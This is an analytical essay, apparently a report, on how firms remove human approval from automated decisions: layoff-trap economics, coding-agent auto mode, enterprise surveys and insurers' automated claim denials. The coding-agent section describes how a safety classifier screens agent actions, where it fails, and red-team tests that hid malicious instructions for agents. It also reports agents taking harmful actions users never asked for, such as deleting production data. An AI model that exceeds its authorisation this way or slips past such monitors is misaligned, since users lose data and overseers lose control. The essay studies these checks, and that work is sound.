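Cheaper AI raises the automation rate by the same amount whether firms decide together or compete. If AI's cost falls from 30 to 10, firms deciding together would automate 55% and five rivals would automate 83%, so the gap stays at 28 percentage points. The gap widens when AI also produces more than a person does, because a firm that automates more than its rivals can then take some of their customers, although no firm gains market share if they all do the same.

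Suppose AI produces 10% more per task, and customers initially spend one and a half times the wage bill on the sector. Five rivals would then automate about 72% of tasks, while the rate they would choose together stays at 35%. Each firm would earn slightly less than if none had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't adjust these earnings for changes in prices. Because the extra output lowers prices, they don't claim that better AI makes people worse off overall.

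They propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales rivals lose when a firm automates that task, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*). With five firms the tax is 28, which raises the cost of the machine from 30 to 58. Each firm then chooses 35% automation on its own. The table applies their formulas to some alternatives.

| Policy | Five rivals automate | Joint rate | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% | 28 |
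| Basic income for everyone | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| All profits go to workers | 58% | 35% | 23 |
| Retraining replaces 60% of lost income | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Automation tax of 28 per task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

However much a firm automates, a basic income adds the same amount to its sales and a profit tax takes the same share of its profit, so neither changes the level of automation that is best for the firm. Sharing profits with workers returns some of the lost spending to the sector, and retraining reduces the amount lost.

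The March 2026 version of the paper says that only an automation tax can fix the problem. That claim is too strong, since a subsidy of 28 for every task a person still does would give firms the same incentive. The abstract that Ganz quoted in August no longer says "only", though it still rules out the other remedies in the table.

In an essay on how to design such a tax, Santens (2026) supports it but disputes the finding on basic income. Santens would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for example through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay. The finding covers only an unconditional payment to everyone, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that payments to displaced workers would reduce the gap.

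Collecting the tax would also be difficult. A government would have to measure how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The result depends most on the assumption that workers spend half their wages in their own sector. An insurance clerk might spend 5% of her wages on insurance. In that case, ℓ is only 3.5. Five rival insurers would automate 69.3% of tasks and a cartel of all five would automate 66.5%, a small gap because most of the lost spending would have gone to supermarkets and landlords.

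Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That may be true for the economy as a whole, but then nearly all the firms in the country would have to act together. Rivalry between insurers explains little of this wider problem, because even a monopoly insurer would ignore the sales that supermarkets lose when it lays people off.

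An economy-wide account also has to include what happens to the money that firms save. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent half, as workers do, five rivals would automate 58% instead of 63%. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models a whole economy in which households save and own shares. In this model, automation lowers consumption when few people own the gains and displaced workers lose skills, and raises it when ownership is broader and productivity gains are larger. A rough comparison with US data puts the United States near the boundary between these outcomes.

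Falling prices are another possible brake. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a scenario of spiralling layoffs, and *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* argues against that scenario on the grounds that when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. Prices also fall in the layoff-trap model, but customers have a fixed amount of money to spend, so firms as a whole don't earn more when people buy more. If lower prices drew in money that people would otherwise have saved or spent abroad, firms would lose less.

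New jobs could remove the problem. If displaced workers replaced all their lost income, both rates would be 70%. If they moved to better-paid work, firms would automate too little, because each would get only part of the extra spending it created. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely for now, since displaced workers in the past had large and lasting losses of earnings. They also consider a version of their model in which wages fall as people lose jobs. Lower wages make automation less attractive, but a gap between the two rates remains wherever firms still choose to automate.

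The model predicts the most excess automation in industries with many small firms, but in practice AI's fixed costs favour automation by large firms. Lashkari, Li and colleagues project in *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation* that 23% of US firms, accounting for 60% of employment, will automate with computer vision by 2035.

Nobody has yet shown that the trap is operating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign would be falling profits during mass layoffs, and that displacement has not reached the necessary scale. Their paper opens with recent technology layoffs, including Block's, but Brunner (2026), in *The Economics of AI Anxiety*, attributes such cuts to over-hiring during the pandemic.

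### Other routes to too much automation

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) accept that layoffs shrink other firms' markets but reach a more hopeful result. They study local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that already use AI and must decide whether to keep a team of specialists working with it. A team lets the firm charge more but must be paid even when business is slow.

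Suppose a firm with a team keeps 90% of its sales after paying for AI and has a payroll of 30. An automated firm keeps 70% and has a payroll of 10. Workers spend 60% of their wages locally, so if every firm automates, each firm's payroll falls by 20 and its sales fall by 12.

| What the other firms do | Sales | Profit with a team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 106 | 65.4 | 64.2 |
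| Automate | 94 | 54.6 | 55.8 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so it is stable for all of them to automate or for all to keep their teams, though every firm earns more when all keep their teams. In the layoff trap, a tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers go without replacement income. In Banerjee and Wang's model, automated firms could instead pay firms with teams a temporary transfer that ends once the teams are back. This works only if clients pay enough extra for work that involves people and local spending matters enough. Otherwise, firms automate regardless of what their rivals do, as in the layoff trap.

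Firms can automate too much even without competition. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe *Inefficient Automation* (2025), by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, as a study of displaced workers who can't borrow while they move to new work. A clerk who needs two years to retrain could borrow against her future wages to get through them. If no bank will lend to her, she has to cut her spending sharply, and the firm that replaced her ignores that hardship.

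This happens even with a single firm. In the layoff trap, by contrast, a monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it automates only as much as maximizes its own profits. Beraja and Zorzi would slow automation to protect workers, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would slow it even if only profits mattered.

Firms that chose together would not necessarily automate less. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models firms that each ignore how automation raises inequality and the risk of a revolt. In the model, a state run for the owners takes that risk into account, which gives it a reason to limit automation. But unless the threat of revolt is weak or capital is scarce, the state prefers to repress workers, which allows more automation.

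### When rivals compete on speed

The layoff trap is about saving wages, so it does little to explain why a firm would remove its last human approval. The invented insurer saved only two of its twenty wages by removing that approval. Competition for customers could matter much more, because a firm that decides faster can take business from its rivals, as a firm with more productive AI does in the model.

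Suppose five insurers each have clerks approve every claim. Dropping the approvals saves an insurer £50,000 a year in wages but lets through errors that cost it £200,000. It also lets the insurer pay claims within a minute, which wins it £100,000 of profit from each rival that still takes three hours. The first insurer to drop its approvals gains £250,000. Once all five have done so, none has a speed advantage, and each is £150,000 worse off than at the start. An insurer that brought its approvals back alone would lose another £250,000.

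Financial trading comes closest to this example. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim looked at two products that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. A gap between their prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. No person can approve a trade in that time, so a firm that wants these profits has to let software act alone. The profit from a typical gap hardly changed, so firms were spending more on speed to compete for much the same prize. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them at short, fixed intervals, so that being a few milliseconds faster would no longer be profitable.

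Most decisions aren't like this. A customer with a wet ceiling may prefer an insurer that pays today to one that pays next week, but probably won't notice the difference between one minute and ten. The invented insurer could cut its delay to 13 minutes by hiring a third clerk, and still keep the approvals. In pricing, a manager can set limits and let software change prices within them. Where a mistake is easy to reverse, a firm can act first and have someone check afterwards. The case for removing approvals to compete on speed is strongest where the first to act takes the whole prize, or where customers notice delays that extra staff can't shorten.

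Software releases can be urgent too, but a missing check can be very expensive. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, after a technician failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that no second technician had reviewed the work. That doesn't show that rivalry led Knight to skip the review, and trading is an unusual industry. There is little direct evidence of firms dropping approvals because their competitors did.

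### When rivals compete on trust

Customers may also pay for human involvement. Banerjee and Wang include this in their model, where specialists improve verification and accountability. They cite a 2026 field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist worked with the AI than when the AI worked alone. That advantage could shrink as AI improves, particularly on tasks where people make the AI's answers worse.

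Clients also have to be able to tell whether someone has checked the work carefully or just signed it off. Suppose an accounting firm can charge £10 extra for work that a person has checked. A careful check costs the firm £8 and a quick glance costs £1. If clients can't see the difference, a careful firm makes £2 per job and a careless one makes £9, so competing for clients' trust rewards firms for appearing to check. Now suppose firms have to compensate clients for errors, which average £1 per job after a careful check and £10 after a glance. The careful firm then makes £1 per job and the careless one loses £1, so careful checking is more profitable even if clients can't see the difference.

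Competition on safety works similarly when failures are costly to the firm itself. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) quotes a calculation by Jones and Tonetti about tasks that make up 1% of the US economy. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, but making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68% at first. The size of the loss depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption about weak links.

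Neely's example is Delta Air Lines, whose system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed on the Sunday before Thanksgiving in 2026. Crews used manual workarounds, and the airline delayed more than 1,000 flights. If the crews had forgotten how to do the calculation, the airline might have had to cancel those flights. Airlines therefore have a commercial reason to keep people who can take over, though not necessarily to have them approve every calculation when the system is working normally. This reason is easy to neglect, because an airline that saves money on training looks more efficient than its rivals until the system fails.

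## How fast are people leaving the loop in software work?

Software development has the best records of who approves a machine's actions. Many programmers now use coding agents, AI programs that read files, edit code and run commands on the programmer's computer. The company that makes the agent can log every command and whether a person approved it.

A programmer can control such an agent at several points. She can approve a plan before the agent starts, or approve each command before the agent runs it. She can also read the finished change, called a pull request at this stage, before it joins the shared code. Someone can also approve the change's release to production, the live system that customers use. People are quickly ceasing to approve individual commands, but the evidence on pull requests and releases is more mixed.

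### From approving to watching

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, users had to approve its commands and file changes unless they altered the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

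Experience may not explain the whole difference. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a shift from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in (being "on the loop").

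They don't step in often, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction leads to about ten actions on average. At that rate, someone who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. In the February study, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so many interruptions have little to do with catching a dangerous mistake.

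Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to this growth, along with better AI, because the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

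The February study also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of these actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, similarly reports from a survey that people verify 69% of AI agents' decisions.

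"Involved in some way" is a much weaker condition than approval. Anthropic had an AI model judge each action from its context, and treats the figure as an upper bound because the model sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic couldn't see whether someone at the customer's firm reviewed the result later. The average is also a poor guide to the riskiest uses, since only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

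People who stop approving commands may still decide what the agent should build. In the 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When the agent made most of the planning decisions too, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions.

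Those sessions were all interactive, with a person typing instructions. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it says is a substantial share of activity, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions overall. The work also moved closer to live systems. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent on deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%.

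### Replacing the approver

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automated check that could approve actions in place of the user. It was a preview that users had to switch on, and Anthropic recommended running it only in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the mechanism. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check, since programmers can review and undo such edits. Before most other actions, such as running a command or changing a file elsewhere, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow a bad action. It first makes a quick judgment that errs towards blocking, then reasons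 more carefully about anything it flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. A person has to decide only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

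Five months after the preview, Anthropic made that check the default. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October it said the default would extend to most of its other Claude apps the following week. Large companies on its Enterprise plan had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to notify their administrators before changing their default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

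Many users had stopped approving commands before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic reported in August that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. By June, about half of users had also written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

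Auto mode therefore removes human review for programmers who used to read every command, unless they switch back to manual approval. Programmers who had turned off all approval requests gain an automated check if they accept the new mode.

### The 1,053 testers

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers then gave the same commands to the classifier.

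The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. The full breakdown follows from the totals that Anthropic published.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. The actual number was 110, which gives a ratio of about 1.1 on Ghanem's measure of whether two checks are independent.

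The testers' attention also declined, as expected from research on vigilance. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance didn't change with the length of the session.

The 13.6% may be too low for working programmers, who would probably read more carefully than testers with nothing of their own at stake. The task was also unusual for the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps towards what the user asked for. The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the experiment, compared with 17% of the real cases in the earlier test.

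Still, the gap is so large that even sizable corrections might not close it. If programmers in real work caught half of all dangerous commands, almost four times the testers' rate, they would still let through about four and a half times as many as the classifier. Longer unattended runs might lead an agent to attempt more dangerous commands, but it would have to attempt more than four times as many before auto mode did worse than those programmers. A careful reviewer who caught 95% would beat the classifier, and Anthropic's advice about production systems assumes such a reviewer.

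Records of actual use are consistent with people approving commands out of habit. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier account of how auto mode works. That rate proves little by itself, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which shows they are willing to say no when a decision interests them. The two rates don't measure the same kind of attention, though, because a user may reject a safe plan just because she prefers another approach.

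Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a production database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged 10 of every 1,000 sessions with manual approval but 30 of every 1,000 in auto mode, the rate of serious harm would be 0.63 per 1,000 sessions with manual approval and 0.72 in auto mode, which reverses the result. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report how often its system flags each kind of session.

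Two outside companies tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, whose miss rate across the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts against Anthropic's models in auto mode succeeded. Most of that resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the permission system turned off. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, also automates approvals, through a permission mode called Auto-review. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model using that mode.

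Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the experiment, and has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells models that are more useful when customers can leave them running for hours. This doesn't make the testers' results wrong, but an independent study of programmers protecting their own systems would be better evidence for a change that affects so many users.

### More code, but who reads it?

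Anthropic says that users submit about 25% more pull requests at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode. Fewer interruptions could well have that effect, but programmers who already produce a lot of code also have more reason to switch off approval requests, and a team may adopt auto mode just as it starts a large project. Without random assignment or a before-and-after comparison of the same people, the 25% could mostly reflect who adopts auto mode.

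A pull request is also only a proposal. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced, but not the amount of software that firms shipped. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) identifies human review as the next bottleneck.

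Human review is the bottleneck here, as it was at the hypothetical claims desk. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 pull requests a day and spends 15 minutes on each, which takes five hours. If the team submits 25% more, she needs another hour and a quarter a day. If she doesn't have that time, either the queue grows or she cuts each review to 12 minutes. With shorter reviews, the productivity gain depends on her reading less carefully, even though the agents' code is no better than before.

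Some of the companies Anthropic presents as auto mode customers do keep this later review. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, research agents work overnight and engineers receive finished pull requests in the morning. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages before engineers review them. The engineers no longer see most of the steps, but they still decide whether to accept the result. That can be a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of commands, if the firm gives them time to read the work.

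### Approval before release

Firms look more hesitant about letting agents change live systems. The technology publication VentureBeat has asked its readers and panel members whether their firms let agents make some production changes after automated tests but no human review. In June 2026, 66% of respondents already allowed this or were building towards it, according to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports that the figure among firms that deploy autonomous agents was 75% in July but 56% in August. Over the same month, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

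The surveys are too small and irregular to establish a trend. Each used a separate group of volunteers, 157 in June and 140 in August, and only about 118 of the August respondents worked at firms with autonomous agents. Support fell even further among senior buyers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August group doesn't explain the overall fall.

July may have been an outlier. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that the share of firms fully trusting automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, from about one in twenty, according to Machine Learning Times. Yet firms reported as many failures as before among agents that had passed those tests, so the most likely explanation is that different people answered. The fall from June to August was ten points, which chance could plausibly produce even in random samples of this size.

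The headline figure also combines what firms do with what they plan. In August, 32% of firms with autonomous agents already exempted specific low-risk agents or changes from review, and another 24% were building towards doing so. A firm that shelves its plan lowers the total without bringing a person back into any decision. The survey is therefore better evidence that some firms are slowing down than that they are reversing.

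Firms would have good reason to slow down. Of the August respondents whose firms test agents before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests in the past year and then caused a failure that customers saw. Plumb cautions that the survey doesn't establish why firms became more careful.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because people may still review and approve that code. AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The first increase of 25 points took about a year and the next about six months. Human developers reviewed the code throughout.

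Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and said that people remained involved where AI had automated parts of it. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Steering could mean a day of close supervision or one sentence of instruction, so the 88% doesn't show how much authority the engineers kept. A single figure also can't show how fast that share is changing.

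Statements from Google since then suggest that its agents' role is growing. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of the company's Gemini models, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at the lab now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it. Choosing experiments takes judgment, and a research manager would otherwise do it. The lab says people can see the agents' reasoning, but it hasn't disclosed how much of the budget the agents control.

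## How fast is it happening in the rest of the economy?

Outside software, few firms publish records of who approved what, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of managers. Managers mostly report that their firms use AI but give it little authority to act alone, and that it has barely changed output or headcount so far. The surveys provide less detail about how particular decisions are made, but some has emerged from lawsuits and disputes with staff in health insurance and customer service.

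### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the US. The most common use was generating text, at 41% of firms. In the UK, the share using any AI had risen from 61% to 71% since early 2025.

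Yet more than 90% of the executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity (sales per employee). The average productivity gain was about 0.29% across all firms, or about 2.6% among the 11% that reported any effect. Both averages are rough because executives picked a range, such as "less than 5%", and the researchers assigned a value to each range.

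The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. But 63% expected no change in their own headcount. UK executives who did expect cuts said about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people, which could leave fewer juniors learning the work.

These forecasts deserve some trust, because executives on the US and UK panels have predicted their own sales and employment a year ahead quite well. But AI is changing faster than ordinary business conditions. In less than a year, UK executives raised their estimate of the share of jobs AI would remove over three years from 0.8% to 1.4%. The executives gave these answers before the much stronger models of 2026, so the true effects are probably larger by now.

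*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. Its survey of nearly 750 corporate executives found productivity gains, which were largest in finance and highly skilled services. The executives expected these gains to grow in 2026. Yotzov and colleagues also found a small positive average, which is possible even when nine firms in ten report no effect, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

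The rest of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as a gain. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure, probably because extra revenue takes time to arrive. Suppose an insurer's staff write letters twice as fast, but it sells no more policies and lays nobody off. Its managers may rightly feel that work has become more productive, even though sales per employee stay the same.

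The studies largely agree about the effect on jobs. Baslandze and colleagues found little sign of a near-term decline in overall employment, though large companies expected AI to reduce their workforce and small ones expected modest growth. Routine clerical work was shrinking, while demand for technical skills was rising.

Official figures for adoption are much lower. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that 18% of businesses used AI in December 2025, and businesses expected that share to reach 21% within six months, according to Yotzov and colleagues, whose own figure for the US was 78%. Part of the gap arises because small firms use AI less and most US businesses are small. The wording of the question also matters, because Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and machine learning for data processing, and some who ticked a box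 might have answered no to a general question about AI. Neither figure shows whether people or AI make the decisions at these firms.

### What people hand over

Usage data come closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts use of its Claude models into automation and augmentation, counting a conversation as automation when someone asks for a result with little further input. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation in 77% of business uses through its API, which lets a company's own software call the model. On the public chat site, Claude.ai, the share was about 50%, up from 43% in the index's first edition that February.

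The shift towards automation then paused. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation rose slightly in both chat and API use between November 2025 and a week in February 2026.

Some of the work people delegate may have moved to other products, so they had not necessarily taken work back from the AI. In the index's next edition, which uses data from spring 2026, Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use its models. That edition gives no overall split between automation and augmentation, but it rates how much the AI decided by itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in the coding agent Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than those in chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

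About two-thirds of that difference arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even when producing the same kind of thing. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so how much people delegate probably depends on the product's design as well as the AI's capability.

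The index doesn't record whether anyone edits or approves the output afterwards. It also covers only one vendor's customers.

### Agents with little authority

UK regulators have asked financial firms more directly about authority. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. AI adoption reached 86% (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026), up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022 (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024).

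In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage. The summary also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they described their own practices to their regulators, which gives them a reason to sound cautious.

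A June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Both surveys could be right despite the apparent contradiction, because "autonomy" is a broader category than "high autonomy". An agent that chooses which files to search has some autonomy, but far less than one that moves a client's money.

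The person who makes the final decision also may not understand the proposal. Outside vendors supplied 53% of the AI systems that the UK firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances about safety, 凤凰网 reports.

Across industries, large organisations are moving faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. This fits the theory that AI's fixed costs favour firms with a lot of work to spread them over.

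Some firms are also setting formal limits on what AI agents may do. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) cites KPMG figures showing that the share of technology companies barring autonomous AI decisions in certain high-risk cases rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. Across industries, KPMG's summary of the same quarter's survey puts the share at 49%. It was 43% in the first quarter, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the general rise was only six percentage points in half a year.

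KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), the previous quarter's technology report, covered 100 business leaders at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Chance would not explain a 45-point jump even in a sample of that size, but a change in who answered or how they read the question could. Companies may also have been setting these rules for the first time as they deployed agents. The 67% would include a firm that bars one use and delegates fifty others.

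The same report lists why technology companies override an AI output. About half named a conflict with legal requirements, and 45% named low confidence or quality scores. Only 29% named a business judgment that differed from the AI's recommendation. In most of these companies, then, a manager's disagreement may not be a recognised reason to override the AI.

A "human in the loop" can also have less oversight than the phrase suggests. In the second quarter, 52% of leaders surveyed by KPMG (2026) planned to have a person validate an agent's outputs without overseeing each action or decision. That may be a sensible use of the person's time when the output is a report, but it's a much weaker check when the agent has already sent a payment by the time someone looks.

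### Health insurance and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx system compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Doctors could reject mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

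The table shows how much doctors' time such a workload needs at different speeds, using the two minutes and twenty minutes that clerks spent at the invented claims desk.

| Time per denial | Total for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 2 minutes | 10,000 hours | 30 |
| 20 minutes | 100,000 hours | 300 |

Cigna's doctors approved the denials, so formally there was a human in the loop. But nobody can weigh a patient's medical history in just over a second, so the denials depended almost entirely on the matching rule.

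Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had been treated. The first point matters for measuring the pace of change because it means an insurer could remove most human judgment from these decisions with old technology. A fast denial can still be correct, since a doctor may have little to weigh if a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis. But it would harm a patient whose file contained a good reason for an exception.

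Customers sued Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it had broken its promise to have doctors review claims individually. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead because the customers had described a plausible legal claim. The judge did not decide whether Cigna had done what they alleged.

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. Families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used those estimates to cut off payment even when the patients' own doctors said they needed more care. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

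The health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the report is right, employees could still disagree with the algorithm in principle, but doing so often would go against their managers' instructions.

The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. This doesn't mean the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980 denials, and some of those patients were probably too ill to appeal. An insurer that counted only successful appeals as errors would find 18 in 10,000, however many its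 system had made.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Automation was growing during this period, but the increase could also have come from a stricter policy applied by people. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the lawsuit's seven claims. The remaining two were about whether UnitedHealth had kept its contract with patients. As in the Cigna case, the judge had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

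### Customer service cuts and partial reversals

Some of the largest job cuts that companies openly attribute to AI have been in customer service. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling many of the conversations. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of these people to other jobs. It also sells such agents to other companies, so the cuts advertised its product.

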